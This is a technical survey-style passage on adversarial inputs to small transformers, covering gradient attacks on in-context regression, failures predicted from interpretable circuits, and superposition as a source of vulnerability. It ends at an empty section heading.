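Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness of In-Context Learning in Transformers for Linear Regression*, applied gradient search to linear regression. Each prompt contains 40 examples (xᵢ, yᵢ) followed by a query x_query. Each x is a vector of 20 numbers, and yᵢ = w · xᵢ, where w is a hidden vector that changes from prompt to prompt. The model has to infer w from the examples and predict w · x_query. Learning a rule from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning.

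The attacker chooses a false answer, y_bad, and tries to make the model predict it by changing some of the examples but not the query. An x-attack changes an example's vector, a y-attack changes its number, and a z-attack changes both. These inputs are continuous, so the search needs no projection.

Even if the attacker changes seven examples, 33 correct ones remain, and 20 are normally enough to determine w, so the correct answer can still be found in principle. But ordinary least squares (OLS), a standard regression method, may also give the wrong answer. It chooses the w that minimises the total squared error over all the examples, so a single extreme example can greatly change the result. A transformer that gives a wrong answer under such an attack may therefore be carrying out a standard algorithm correctly.

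Anwar and colleagues first examined a simplified transformer with one layer and no softmax. After training, its prediction is

ŷ = (1/M) Σᵢ yᵢ xᵢᵀ W x_query,

where M is the number of examples and W is a learned matrix. Earlier research had shown that this amounts to one step of gradient descent on the regression problem. Each example contributes a separate term to the sum, so an attacker can move the prediction to any value by changing one term. Anwar and colleagues prove that this is possible at every stage of training.

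An attacker can change the prediction by editing one label. For example, let x be a single number, with W = 1 and x_query = 1, and let the four examples (x, y) be (1, 2), (−1, −2), (1, 2) and (−1, −2). The prediction is the average of the products xy, which is 8/4 = 2, the correct answer. To change it to 10, the products must add up to 40. The last three examples contribute 6, so changing the first label from 2 to 34 is enough. Changing the first x from 1 to 17 has the same effect.

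### Gradient attacks on larger regression models

The formula for the one-layer model does not work as well on standard transformers. When Anwar and colleagues used it to attack GPT-2-style models of different depths, the predictions moved far from the correct answer but did not reach y_bad.

Gradient search was more successful. It picks examples at random, sets the values under attack to zero, and adjusts them to reduce (ŷ − y_bad)². On an eight-layer model, changing a single x vector brought the average error very close to zero. Attacks on labels usually had to change several examples. Changing both x and its label worked slightly better than changing x alone, especially when the attacker could change only one example.

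These results are squared errors averaged over 1,000 prompts and three training runs, and a few large misses could dominate the average. Anwar and colleagues do not report success rates, so the share of prompts on which the prediction comes close to y_bad is unknown.

Attacks that change one label may be difficult partly because of the search method. Anwar and colleagues had the same difficulty when they attacked OLS with 1,000 steps and a learning rate of 0.01. But an OLS prediction is a weighted sum of the labels, so changing any label with a nonzero weight can produce any target.

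The search might still fail because gradient descent can be slow when it changes only one label. In a rough calculation with 40 examples in 20 dimensions, the squared weight of one label averages about 0.026, so each step of plain gradient descent closes about 2 × 0.01 × 0.026 = 0.05% of the remaining gap between the prediction and the target. After 1,000 steps, about 59% of the gap is left. Attacking seven labels together leaves only about 2.5%. More steps or a larger learning rate would probably make the single-label attack on OLS much more effective, and the same may be true for some transformers.

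Deeper transformers were not consistently more robust. Longer prompts improved robustness when the attacker could change a fixed number of examples, but not when the limit was a fixed proportion of them.

### Adversarial training

Anwar and colleagues also trained models on attacked prompts. At each step of this training, they created the attack with five steps of gradient search, then trained the model to give the correct answer. One version used attacked prompts for all 500,000 training steps. The other trained normally for 500,000 steps, then on attacked prompts for another 100,000. Both versions became more robust, with little difference between them, so 100,000 additional steps were enough to get most of the benefit.

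The protection was strongest against the kind of attack used in training. Training against x-attacks also helped considerably against z-attacks, which is unsurprising because 20 of the 21 numbers in an example belong to x. It helped less against y-attacks. Models trained against attacks on three examples could also become much more resistant to attacks on seven. Training against y-attacks moderately reduced accuracy on clean prompts, while training against the other two kinds had little effect.

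The models may now detect extreme examples and give them less weight, as robust regression methods do. Anwar and colleagues did not examine the internal mechanism, so the training might instead have made successful attacks harder for a gradient search to find. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a stronger search still fooled the model on most texts after adversarial training. Attacks with more steps and new starting values would help test whether the same is true here.

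### Transfer as evidence about algorithms

Two systems that compute the same function give the same output on every input, so an attack on one must work on the other, even if their internal components are completely different. Anwar and colleagues used this to examine claims that transformers solve regression by OLS or by one step of gradient descent.

Anwar and colleagues first transferred attacks between transformers, counting a transfer as successful only if the second model also predicted y_bad. Attacks on three x vectors transferred well between models with three or six layers, including models with different random starting weights. Transfer generally got worse as the models grew, even between models of the same size. They suggest that larger transformers may learn different algorithms from different starting weights. The 16-layer model behaved unusually in several comparisons, and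 the 12-layer and two-layer models sometimes did too, so the trend may depend partly on a few individual models.

They compared OLS's predictions with the transformers' on the same attacked prompts. The disagreement grew as y_bad moved further from the correct answer. With x-attacks, it was larger when the search had targeted a transformer than when it had targeted OLS. So prompts made for OLS led some of the transformers to similar predictions, while prompts made for the transformers often exploited weaknesses that OLS doesn't share. With y-attacks, this difference appeared only for the 12-layer and 16-layer models.

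Each large disagreement is a counterexample to the claim that the transformer computes OLS on all inputs. It is weaker evidence against the claim that it approximates OLS on prompts like those in its training data. The attacks do not limit the size of a changed example, so they can easily produce values absent from the training data. Layer normalisation and saturated attention may distort such values even if the model closely approximates OLS on ordinary ones.

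A targeted attack can also fail to transfer between models that run the same algorithm with slightly different parameters. In the single-label example, a second model that also takes one step of gradient descent, but with W = 0.8, would predict 8 on the attacked prompt instead of the target of 10. The failure of the one-layer attacks on GPT-2-style models is therefore good evidence that those models do not take the particular step in the formula, but it doesn't rule out a step with a different W.

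An attack that transfers from one model to another is weak evidence that the two share an algorithm, because an extreme example can mislead many regression methods. The one-layer attacks caused large errors in all the transformers that Anwar and colleagues tested. The evidence is stronger when an attack drives both models to the same false target, because they must then respond to the changed example in nearly the same way.

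The suggestion that different starting weights lead to different algorithms is plausible given later work. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) examined hundreds of transformers trained independently on one artificial classification task and found that they followed several distinct rules on inputs unlike their training data. Two regression models could similarly agree on ordinary prompts but treat an extreme example differently. If so, failed transfer would show that the models generalise differently, but not necessarily that they handle the prompts they trained on differently.

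A researcher could separate some of these explanations by limiting the attacked values to the range found in training and then gradually relaxing the limit. If the transformer and OLS disagree even within that range, this is evidence against the claim that the transformer implements OLS. If they disagree only beyond it, the researcher could compare the optimised inputs with random ones that have equally large values. If the random inputs cause just as much disagreement, the likely cause is that the model handles large values poorly in general.

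## Predicting failures from a known mechanism

Researchers can also look for adversarial inputs without a gradient search, by starting from an explanation of how a circuit computes its answer. They deduce an input on which that computation should go wrong, then run the model on it. If the model fails as predicted, the result supports the explanation, though less strongly if other explanations predict the same failure.

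### A bracket counter that takes an average

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero, so each neuron has few connections and a person can follow them. To isolate the circuit for a task, they removed as many neurons and channels as they could while keeping the loss on that task below a target. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar overall performance.

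One task is to close a Python list. The correct next token is one closing bracket if the list is flat, and a double closing bracket if it lies inside another list. Gao and colleagues describe the circuit in three steps:

1. **Detection.** The embedding of an opening bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream. A head in layer 2 combines them into a single value that is high at opening brackets.
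2. **Averaging.** This head's queries are almost zero and its keys are constant, so all positions receive about the same score. The softmax gives each of the n tokens a weight of about 1/n, and the head writes the average of the detector over the context to residual channel 1249. The size of this average represents the nesting depth.
3. **Thresholding.** A head in layer 4 uses the depth as its query. When the depth is low, nearly all its attention goes to an attention sink, which absorbs attention that the head does not need. When the depth is high enough, attention moves to the context, and the head writes evidence for a double closing bracket.

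If the context has o opening brackets and the detector has the value v at each of them, the depth signal is

depth = o × v / n.

The signal therefore depends on context length as well as the number of brackets. Adding tokens lowers it, and adding irrelevant opening brackets raises it.

**Example of context dilution.** Suppose v is 1 and the model predicts a double closing bracket whenever the depth signal exceeds 0.15.

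| Input | Opening brackets | Tokens | Depth signal | Predicted answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | Single | Single |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Double | Double |
| Nested list with many more items | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | Single | Double |
| Flat list after a comment with three unmatched brackets | 4 | 20 | 0.20 | Double | Single |

Gao and colleagues found both kinds of error. When they made nested lists very long, both the full model and the pruned circuit wrongly predicted a single closing bracket. According to the paper, this effect correlated exactly with the activation of channel 1249, which shrank in proportion to 1/n. In the distractor test, unmatched opening brackets in a code comment made the model predict a double closing bracket for a flat list. Similar 1/n reasoning about Redwood's bracket classifier led to a prediction that has not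 been tested.

### Other explanations for the long-list failures

The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar capability. Gao and colleagues reasonably conclude that the weakness is not peculiar to sparse models, but the dense models may not be taking an average. They also report that largely the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict. Long nested lists may be rare in the training data, or a model may fail to detect a distant opening bracket for some other reason.

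Adding neutral text before the list could settle this. Under the averaging explanation, the added text should dilute the signal as much as extra items inside the list would. If only distance matters, it should do no harm, because the distance from the opening brackets to the end of the list stays the same.

How the list grows should also matter. Adding items to one inner list lowers the average, but adding more inner lists also adds opening brackets, which can keep the average up. In the example above, a nested list of 40 tokens with eight opening brackets has a depth signal of 0.20, the same as the short list. A model whose only problem was length would fail on both kinds of long list.

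Closing brackets play no role in the published description of the detector. If the description is accurate, completed lists earlier in a program should mislead the model in the same way as unmatched brackets in a comment. If they don't, some other component must be subtracting the closed brackets, and the description is incomplete.

The mechanism can also suggest where length is unlikely to cause trouble. Gao and colleagues describe another circuit that closes strings with the right kind of quotation mark. Its attention head looks for the opening quote instead of averaging over everything. Suppose the opening quote scores 8 points higher than every other token. Its share of the attention is

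e⁸ / (e⁸ + n − 1),

which is 99.7% with 10 tokens and 96.8% with 100. Over the same range, one token's share in the bracket counter falls from 10% to 1%.

This approach needs a model that people can understand in unusual detail. Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day interpreting each circuit, and their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable capability. They say they are "reasonably confident" in the bracket explanation, but it omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons, which have 1,217 connections to the rest of the network. These omitted parts may contain other weaknesses.

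### Two repeated names in GPT-2 Small

Wang and colleagues had used the same approach to study how a dense model, GPT-2 Small, completes the sentence about Mary and John. Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and record its position. Induction heads provide similar information by attending to the token after the first "John". S-inhibition heads then carry this information to the end of the sentence, where it makes the name-mover heads attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", which they copy.

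Wang and colleagues summarise this as a three-step algorithm: find all the names, remove any that occur more than once, and output the one that remains. If both names occur twice, the algorithm has no name left to output. They therefore wrote prompts in which Mary is still the obvious recipient of John's gift, but an extra sentence before he gives it, such as "Mary had a good day", repeats the correct name.

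As a control, they used the same templates but put the wrong name in the extra sentence.

| Prompts | Mean logit difference | Mean probability of the correct name | Model prefers the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra sentence with the wrong name | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra sentence with the correct name | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that the errors depend on which name the extra sentence repeats, as the explanation predicts, and not just on the added length. But any mechanism that avoids repeated names would probably produce the same pattern, regardless of which heads implement it.

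Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these simple examples without the circuit, given enough effort. They also say they don't fully understand the failures. On the adversarial prompts, the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", a pattern that does not occur in the prompts used to find the circuit.

The three-step algorithm also predicts more errors than GPT-2 Small made. A model that discarded both names would have to guess, and would presumably be wrong about half the time. GPT-2 Small still preferred the correct name on 76.6% of the prompts, so it must have some way to distinguish two repeated names.

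### S2 hacking: a circuit that outperforms its model

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran similar prompts through the full model and the isolated circuit. They generated 200 prompts of each type. The correct name appeared once, twice or three times, and the wrong name always appeared twice.

| Times the correct name appears | Logit difference, complete model | Logit difference, original circuit |
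|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 |

The full model's predictions became less certain, as Wang and colleagues had found. The isolated circuit kept working, and with three occurrences its logit difference was more than twice the full model's. This is surprising if the circuit carries out the three-step algorithm, because that algorithm should fail on both new types of prompt.

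This happens because researchers isolate a circuit by replacing the activity outside it with averages, which also cuts any connection that the circuit leaves out. In the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes connections from the second "John" to the duplicate-token heads but none from a second "Mary". When the new prompts repeat "Mary", the isolated circuit cannot detect the repetition, so it suppresses "John" as before and gives the correct answer.

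Nainani and colleagues call this S2 hacking, where S2 is the second occurrence of the subject, John. They stress that it is a by-product of isolating the circuit and does not explain how GPT-2 Small solves these prompts. In the complete model, for example, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

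They then looked for the circuits that the full model uses on the new prompts. These circuits still included all 26 original heads and all 110 original connections. Adding ten connections from the second "Mary" lowered the circuit's logit difference from 2.722 to 1.621, which is about 77% of the model's. For prompts with three occurrences of the correct name, adding 20 connections lowered it from 3.174 to 0.974, while the model's was 1.227.

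The original circuit contained the relevant heads, but the ordinary prompts had not revealed all the connections between them. Wang and colleagues correctly predicted the complete model's failures on adversarial prompts, even though their isolated circuit would hardly have failed on them. Running an adversarial input through both the model and the circuit is a useful check, because a circuit that explains a failure should reproduce it.

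Nainani and colleagues also partly explained how the model chooses between two repeated names. The model's mean logit difference was about 2.8 when the correct name came first in the prompt and 1.2 when the wrong name did. Head 2.2, which passes information from one token to the next, attended much more strongly to whichever name appeared first. This suggests a more targeted attack that repeats both names and always puts the wrong one first.

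They say that the model prefers the correct name about 89% of the time when it appears twice, which seems much better than the 76.6% in the earlier study. But the figure appears to be a conversion of the mean logit difference into a probability:

1 / (1 + e^(−2.118)) = 0.893.

The same conversion gives 97% for Wang and colleagues' original prompts, but the actual figure was 99.3%, so the two percentages are not comparable. The mean logit differences of 2.118 and 1.23 do differ, perhaps because the studies used different sentences or a different mix of name orders.

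### Sorted lists with close numbers and large gaps

McDougall's October 2023 puzzle in the series *Mech Interp Challenge* used a one-layer transformer with two attention heads and no MLP. The model sees an unsorted list, a separator and then the sorted list, and learns to predict each next number in the sorted part. For the list 7 5 12 3, it should output 3 after the separator, then 5 after the 3, and so on. McDougall asked participants to present adversarial examples and explain why they work.

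His solution, published the following month in *Mech Interp Challenge*, explains that each number in the sorted part attends to the smallest number in the list that is larger than itself, and a head copies that number to the output. One head handles values from about 28 to 37, and the other handles most of the rest.

Putting three close numbers in a list, such as 14, 15 and 16, doesn't work as an attack. The smallest number often attends more to the largest than to the middle one, so attention alone suggests that the model will skip 15. But when a head attends to a number, it also slightly raises the logits of numbers just below it and slightly lowers those of numbers just above it, so attending to 16 also slightly raises the logit of 15.

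**Example of close numbers.** Suppose 14 gives 45% of its attention to 15 and 55% to 16. Full attention to 15 would add 10 to the logit of 15 and subtract 2 from that of 16. Full attention to 16 would add 10 to the logit of 16 and 4 to that of 15. The results are

logit(15) = 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 4 = 6.7,

logit(16) = 0.55 × 10 − 0.45 × 2 = 4.6.

The model correctly outputs 15. With these numbers, it would fail only if 16 received more than two thirds of the attention. A participant, Vlad K, noticed the odd attention patterns and how the model compensates for them.

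Large gaps do cause errors, according to McDougall, who attributes this to their rarity in the training data. The post gives no error rate. Urdshals and Urdshals (2025), in *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, trained the same kind of model on lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50, where the average gap between neighbours is about 4.7. The probability that a particular gap is at least g is

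C(52 − g, 10) / C(51, 10),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. About 4.5% of these lists therefore contain a gap of 20 or more, but only about one in 2,200 contains a gap of 30 or more. Their training set of 150,000 lists would include roughly 70 of the latter.

Rarity might explain why training didn't correct a weakness, but it doesn't identify the weakness. One possible weakness is that the attention score falls as the next number gets further away, until numbers the model has already output receive as much attention as the correct one. To test this, a researcher could keep the rest of the list the same, gradually widen one gap, and check whether attention to the correct number falls before the answer changes.

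The same attack may not work on every model with this task and architecture. In the baseline model that Urdshals and Urdshals trained, the heads first handled overlapping ranges of numbers and later divided the numbers between them. During that later stage, the loss fell on ordinary lists but not on lists whose numbers had an average gap of 2.2. When they trained another model on lists with these smaller gaps, one head instead learned to lower the logits of the numbers it attended to. Using an explanation of one trained model to predict another's failures is therefore risky, particularly if the gaps in their training data differ.

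### Decoy objects in MemoryDT

The predictions in the examples so far came from the steps of a circuit. *Features and Adversaries in MemoryDT* (Bloom and Bailey, 2023) makes predictions from a feature, a direction in the model's vectors that represents some property of the input, without first working out the circuit that uses it. MemoryDT is a transformer that chooses an agent's actions in a small grid world. The agent starts beside a key or a ball, called the instruction, walks along a corridor, and must turn towards the matching object at the end. On the usual route, it sees the instruction only at the start.

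The model represents each view of the grid as a sum of embeddings, one for each item at each position:

O = Σ I(i, j, c) × f(i, j, c).

Here I is 1 if item c is at position (i, j) and 0 otherwise, and f is the embedding for that combination. A key has a separate embedding for each square, and the design does not force these embeddings to be similar.

Bloom and Bailey applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to the embeddings for keys and balls in squares where the instruction might appear. The first direction separated keys from balls regardless of position, and they took it to be a general instruction feature.

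If the model simply adds up this feature, a few misplaced objects should outweigh the real instruction. With a key as the instruction, the researchers added a ball at each of two other squares where an instruction might appear. If, for example, the key contributes +1.0 to the feature and each ball contributes −0.7, the total is −0.4, and the model should behave as if the instruction were a ball.

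They measured the effect as a fraction of the change from actually replacing the instruction:

(LD_decoys − LD_original) / (LD_replaced − LD_original),

where LD is the difference between the logits for turning left and right. Two decoys usually produced 80–90% of the full change, and at best 92%. Single decoys were less predictable. In about half the cases one decoy had roughly half the effect, but in others it had almost none. In one situation a key in one square produced 43% of the change, and a key in the other produced only 3%.

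Bloom and Bailey found that the two decoys moved the instruction feature less than a real replacement did, which may explain why the effect was incomplete. When they changed the feature directly inside the model, without adding any objects, the model's preference for left or right responded in much the same way, which is good evidence that the decoys work through this feature. However, with one arrangement of the objects at the end of the corridor, the model kept its original preference even when they reversed the feature. The decoys also worked on a similar model with a different type of MLP.

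It is debatable whether these inputs have a clear correct answer, and so whether they count as adversarial. The object beside the agent hasn't changed, so the agent should still go to the matching object. But the environment never produces a view with extra keys or balls in those squares, and Bloom and Bailey added only the embedding for the object's type, not its colour. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence about how the model represents the instruction than about mistakes it would make in ordinary use.

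### How much a correct prediction confirms

A correct prediction counts for more when rival explanations make the failure unlikely. In terms of odds,

new odds = old odds × P(failure | mechanism) / P(failure | rival).

Suppose the bracket counter has a 90% chance of failing on long lists if the averaging explanation is right, and a 60% chance if the rival explanation, that length is generally difficult, is right. Observing the failure then multiplies the odds in favour of averaging by only 1.5. Suppose also that neutral text before the list has a 90% chance of causing failures under the averaging explanation, but only a 10% chance under the rival. Observing those failures multiplies the odds by nine. These probabilities are invented, but they show why controls matter more than a high error rate.

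A prediction tests only the parts of an explanation it depends on. For example, long lists would dilute the signal in the same way if a different head calculated the average. The errors match channel 1249, which makes the account by Gao and colleagues more specific, but the two could be correlated because the channel and the answer both respond to length. To check, a researcher could raise the channel on a long nested list to its value on a short one and see whether the model then answers correctly. Bloom and Bailey ran this kind of test when they changed the instruction feature directly.

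When a prediction fails, the explanation behind it may need only a small correction. The sorting model's success on close numbers shows that attention alone is an incomplete explanation, but not that the heads were misidentified. Similarly, the results with repeated names changed the account of which connections the 26 heads use, but not which heads are involved.

### Failures that this reasoning would miss

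An explanation leads researchers to inputs that disturb the steps it describes. A gradient search has no such preference, so it can find errors that come from the omitted parts of the model. In the bracket counter, the explanation treats every token other than an opening bracket as contributing nothing to the detector. Some may contribute a little. With the invented values from the dilution example, take a flat list with one opening bracket and 19 other tokens. If each of those tokens contributes 0.12, the depth signal is

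(1 + 19 × 0.12) / 20 = 0.164,

which is enough for the wrong answer.

To look for such tokens without changing the correct answer, the user could let the search change the items in the list, keep all the brackets unchanged, and exclude candidates that contain brackets or end the list. A researcher working only from the three-step description would have little reason to try particular words or numbers.

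In GPT-2 Small, a search could vary the two names and keep the rest of the original sentence fixed, since the known mechanism doesn't predict which names cause the model's occasional errors. The search would need to use one shared vector for both occurrences of the repeated name, as with mirrored digits in a palindrome. For the sorting model, the search could look for difficult combinations near 28 and 37, where one head takes over from the other, and would have to recalculate the correct order after every change.

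But gradient search also misses some failures that can be predicted from the mechanism. Algorithm 1 keeps the number of tokens fixed, so a search that starts from a short nested list can't show that adding items causes an error. It also can't add the extra sentence that repeats "Mary". Someone who knows the mechanism can write starting examples of different lengths or structures, and the algorithm can then search among the tokens that fit them.

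The failures most worth studying after such a search are those where the quantity the explanation relies on looks normal. If MemoryDT turns the wrong way but its instruction feature hasn't changed, or the bracket counter fails while channel 1249 has the right value, the error must come from elsewhere in the model.

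## Interference between features as a cause of adversarial inputs

A model can also fail because of a feature unrelated to the task. Under superposition, a model represents more features than it has dimensions, so some feature directions must overlap. Activating one feature then changes the value read out for another. This is called interference.

### Three features in two dimensions

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey of the subject, includes an example with three features in a plane. Their directions w₁, w₂ and w₃ have length 1 and lie 120 degrees apart, so the dot product of any two is −0.5. The model stores the feature values x₁, x₂ and x₃ as a single vector,

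h = x₁w₁ + x₂w₂ + x₃w₃,

and reads feature 1 by taking the dot product with w₁:

w₁ · h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃.

| Features switched on | Readout of feature 1 | Readout of feature 2 | Readout of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is on, the two false readings are negative, so a ReLU replaces them with zero. When all three features are on, features 2 and 3 cancel feature 1 completely. Orthogonal directions would prevent this, because w₁ · h would equal x₁ whatever the values of the other features, but three orthogonal directions need three dimensions.

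If features are either on or off, a more elaborate readout could still identify which two are on, since each pair gives a different h. But neither that readout nor any later layer could distinguish all three features being on from none being on, because h is zero in both cases.

Interference can make a palindrome classifier accept a string that is not a palindrome. Suppose feature 1 means "a pair of digits does not match", feature 2 means "the string begins with 2" and feature 3 means "the string contains two 4s". The string 2 7 4 1 1 4 9 2 activates all three. Interference from features 2 and 3 reduces the mismatch readout to 0, so the classifier accepts the string. The string 3 7 5 1 1 5 9 3 has the same mismatch, between 7 and 9, but neither of the other features, so its readout is 1 and the classifier rejects it.

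Random testing may never reveal such an error. If each feature is on in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, all three are on in one input in a million. Training also puts little pressure on the model to prevent it. The survey compares two ways of storing two on-off features in one dimension. Keeping one and ignoring the other gives an average squared error of p, where p is the probability that a feature is on. Storing them in opposite directions and reading them with a ReLU gives 2p². At p = 0.01, the second method reduces the error from 0.01 to 0.0002, although it fails whenever both features are on.

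### The first robustness experiment

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it. They varied how often each feature was zero, because sparser features lead the network to use more superposition. They attacked each network by changing its input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. Vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension.

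A short calculation suggests why vulnerability to attack grows with the number of features per dimension. If n unit directions are spread evenly over m dimensions, the squared overlaps of one direction with all of them, including itself, add up to n/m. For three directions in the plane, the sum is 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 3/2. The best attack of length η changes a linear readout by η√(n/m), so the squared change is proportional to the number of features per dimension. The ReLU and the learned biases make the real relationship less exact.

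Elhage and colleagues first tried gradient attacks, but these worked poorly when features were very sparse, because the ReLUs were at zero 99% of the time and passed no gradient back. So they calculated the attacks directly from the weights. Someone who used only gradient search could have mistaken these networks for robust ones.

The experiment varied superposition indirectly by changing sparsity, which also changed the inputs under attack. Elhage and colleagues also hesitated to say how far superposition explains adversarial examples in practice. But they point out that more data might not remove the weakness, because superposition can be the best solution even with unlimited sparse data.

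### Attacks on a compressed classifier

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task where the input contains a block of numbers for each class, and the correct class is the one whose block has the largest sum. This rule is exact, so they could recalculate the correct answer after every attack and count only real errors.

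Their network compresses the input x to m dimensions with a matrix W_e, then calculates the logit of each class c as w_c · W_e x. To raise the logit of class b relative to class a as much as possible with a change of fixed length, the attacker should choose

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_b − w_a).

If the class directions overlap, this formula also changes the inputs of unrelated classes. Gradient attacks found almost the same direction as the formula. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30. For random directions it was about zero.

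That agreement is weak evidence for superposition, because in a linear network the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two logits. A gradient attack should therefore match it whether or not the directions overlap. When researchers repeated the experiments in 2026, their attacks matched the formula almost perfectly even in networks with one dimension per class, where the attacks generally failed to cause errors.

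Changing the number of classes per dimension is more informative. The table gives the percentage of inputs that the network still classified correctly under attack.

| Classes per dimension | 2 dimensions, original | 2 dimensions, replication | 5 dimensions, original | 5 dimensions, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7 | 100 | 92.0 | 97.3 |
| 2 | 75.8 | 79.5 | 87.2 | 70.5 |
| 3 | 31.0 | 50.4 | 59.0 | 50.6 |
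| 4 | 11.1 | 18.7 | 33.5 | 30.1 |

Going down a column adds classes as well as superposition, and the extra classes might make the task itself harder. But the number of classes alone cannot explain the gap between eight classes in two dimensions, which gave 11.1%, and ten classes in five dimensions, which gave 87.2%. The replication gave 18.7% and 70.5% for the same two settings.

In a separate test with one dimension per class, Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial inputs in 1,000 attempts. The network had learned orthogonal directions, and any change to an input that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. Three of the four percentages in the first row are still below 100, probably because the count of failures includes ordinary mistakes and inputs whose correct class changed.

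The replication's figures differ partly because its networks trained for four times as long. Its attacks also used random restarts, which the original paper describes but the released code omits. The replicators think these stronger attacks often lowered accuracy in five dimensions. They also compared individual pairs of classes and found that attacks succeeded more often on pairs with more interference. This is more direct evidence than the cosine similarities.

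Stevinson and colleagues then tested whether attacks on one network work on another. They varied how often different classes' inputs occurred together, because these correlations affect how a network arranges its directions. When inputs were uncorrelated, networks with different starting weights learned different arrangements, and 5% of attacks transferred. With correlations between pairs of classes, 33% transferred. A stronger pattern that linked all the classes produced nearly identical arrangements, and 98% transferred.

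The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. Stevinson and colleagues took vision transformers that sorted pictures into ten classes and inserted a narrow layer before the output. As they widened this layer from two dimensions to ten, the average overlap between class directions fell from about 0.61 to 0.12. The overlaps also became much worse predictors of which classes an attack would affect, with the correlation falling from 0.89 to 0.16.

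Yet accuracy under attack stayed between 11.5% and 13.8% at every width. The researchers take this as evidence that low capacity isn't the only cause of vulnerability. It also means that removing most of the interference in the last layer hardly helped. Interference may have remained in earlier layers, or the attacks may have used a different weakness. The researchers claim only that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability, not that it is necessary.

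### Adversarial training and the amount of superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue that interference between features may be the main cause of adversarial inputs. They trained 30 networks like those of Elhage and colleagues, each with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The networks ranged from one where every feature was always on to one where each was on 10% of the time. When they calculated attacks from the weights, the correlation between vulnerability and features per dimension was about 0.99.

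Under gradient attacks, vulnerability also tended to rise with the number of features per dimension, but it dropped sharply where the networks stored features in opposite pairs. Vulnerability therefore depends on the arrangement of the feature directions as well as their number per dimension.

Gorton and Lewis also trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs. At the same sparsity, these networks were more robust than ordinary ones and had fewer features per dimension. In the example they show, interference was half that of the ordinary network. This partly addresses the objection to manipulating sparsity, because the amount of superposition changed while the original data stayed the same. But many of these networks were more robust than expected from their level of superposition, so adversarial training probably changed something else too.

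Gorton and Lewis had no direct measure of superposition for ResNet18, an image classifier, so they used sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reconstruct a model's activations from a small number of learned features. The reconstructions were more accurate for more robust models, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. However, adversarial training might make activations easier to reconstruct for some other reason. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Bereska and colleagues (2025) used a different measure and found that the effective number of features can increase as a model becomes more robust.

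### Predictive but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute adversarial examples to patterns that a model learns from its data. They define a feature as a function f that maps each input x to a number. With two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y f(x) is clearly positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input. Features that are useful but not robust improve accuracy on ordinary data, so training favours them, but an adversary can change the input so that they indicate the wrong class.

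To test this, Ilyas and colleagues picked a random new class for each training image and changed the image slightly until a standard classifier chose that class. They then labelled the image with the new class. The labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these images classified unaltered test images well. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns useful for real classification.

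The result doesn't exclude superposition. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the altered images activate overlapping combinations of useful features, which another network can also learn from. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't depend on useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in a particular set of weights. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) divides fragile features into those tied to patterns that people recognise and those that are accidents of the dataset.

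Fragile features can easily arise in token tasks. Suppose half the training strings for a palindrome classifier are palindromes and the rest are random strings of twenty digits. A model that checks only whether the first and last digits match is right about 95% of the time. One that checks five of the ten pairs is right about 99.9995% of the time, but it would still accept any string whose only mismatch is in an unchecked pair, even if all its feature directions were orthogonal.

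For such tasks, the permitted changes are those that leave the correct answer the same, as in the rule-based definition of an adversarial input.

### Approximate algorithms

A model can also use a suitable method that is accurate only for some inputs. For example, the bracket counter loses track of nesting in long lists because its average shrinks with length, even if no features overlap.

These explanations can overlap. An average that works well on short lists, for example, is also a predictive but fragile feature. In the two-layer palindrome design described earlier, the scores of all ten digits lie along one dimension, so two of them can be nearly equal even if the digits' embeddings are orthogonal. This approximation is part of the algorithm, but it comes from the same shortage of dimensions that produces superposition. For a particular error, identifying which quantity went wrong is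 more useful than choosing a single explanation.

### Tests for a token-based circuit

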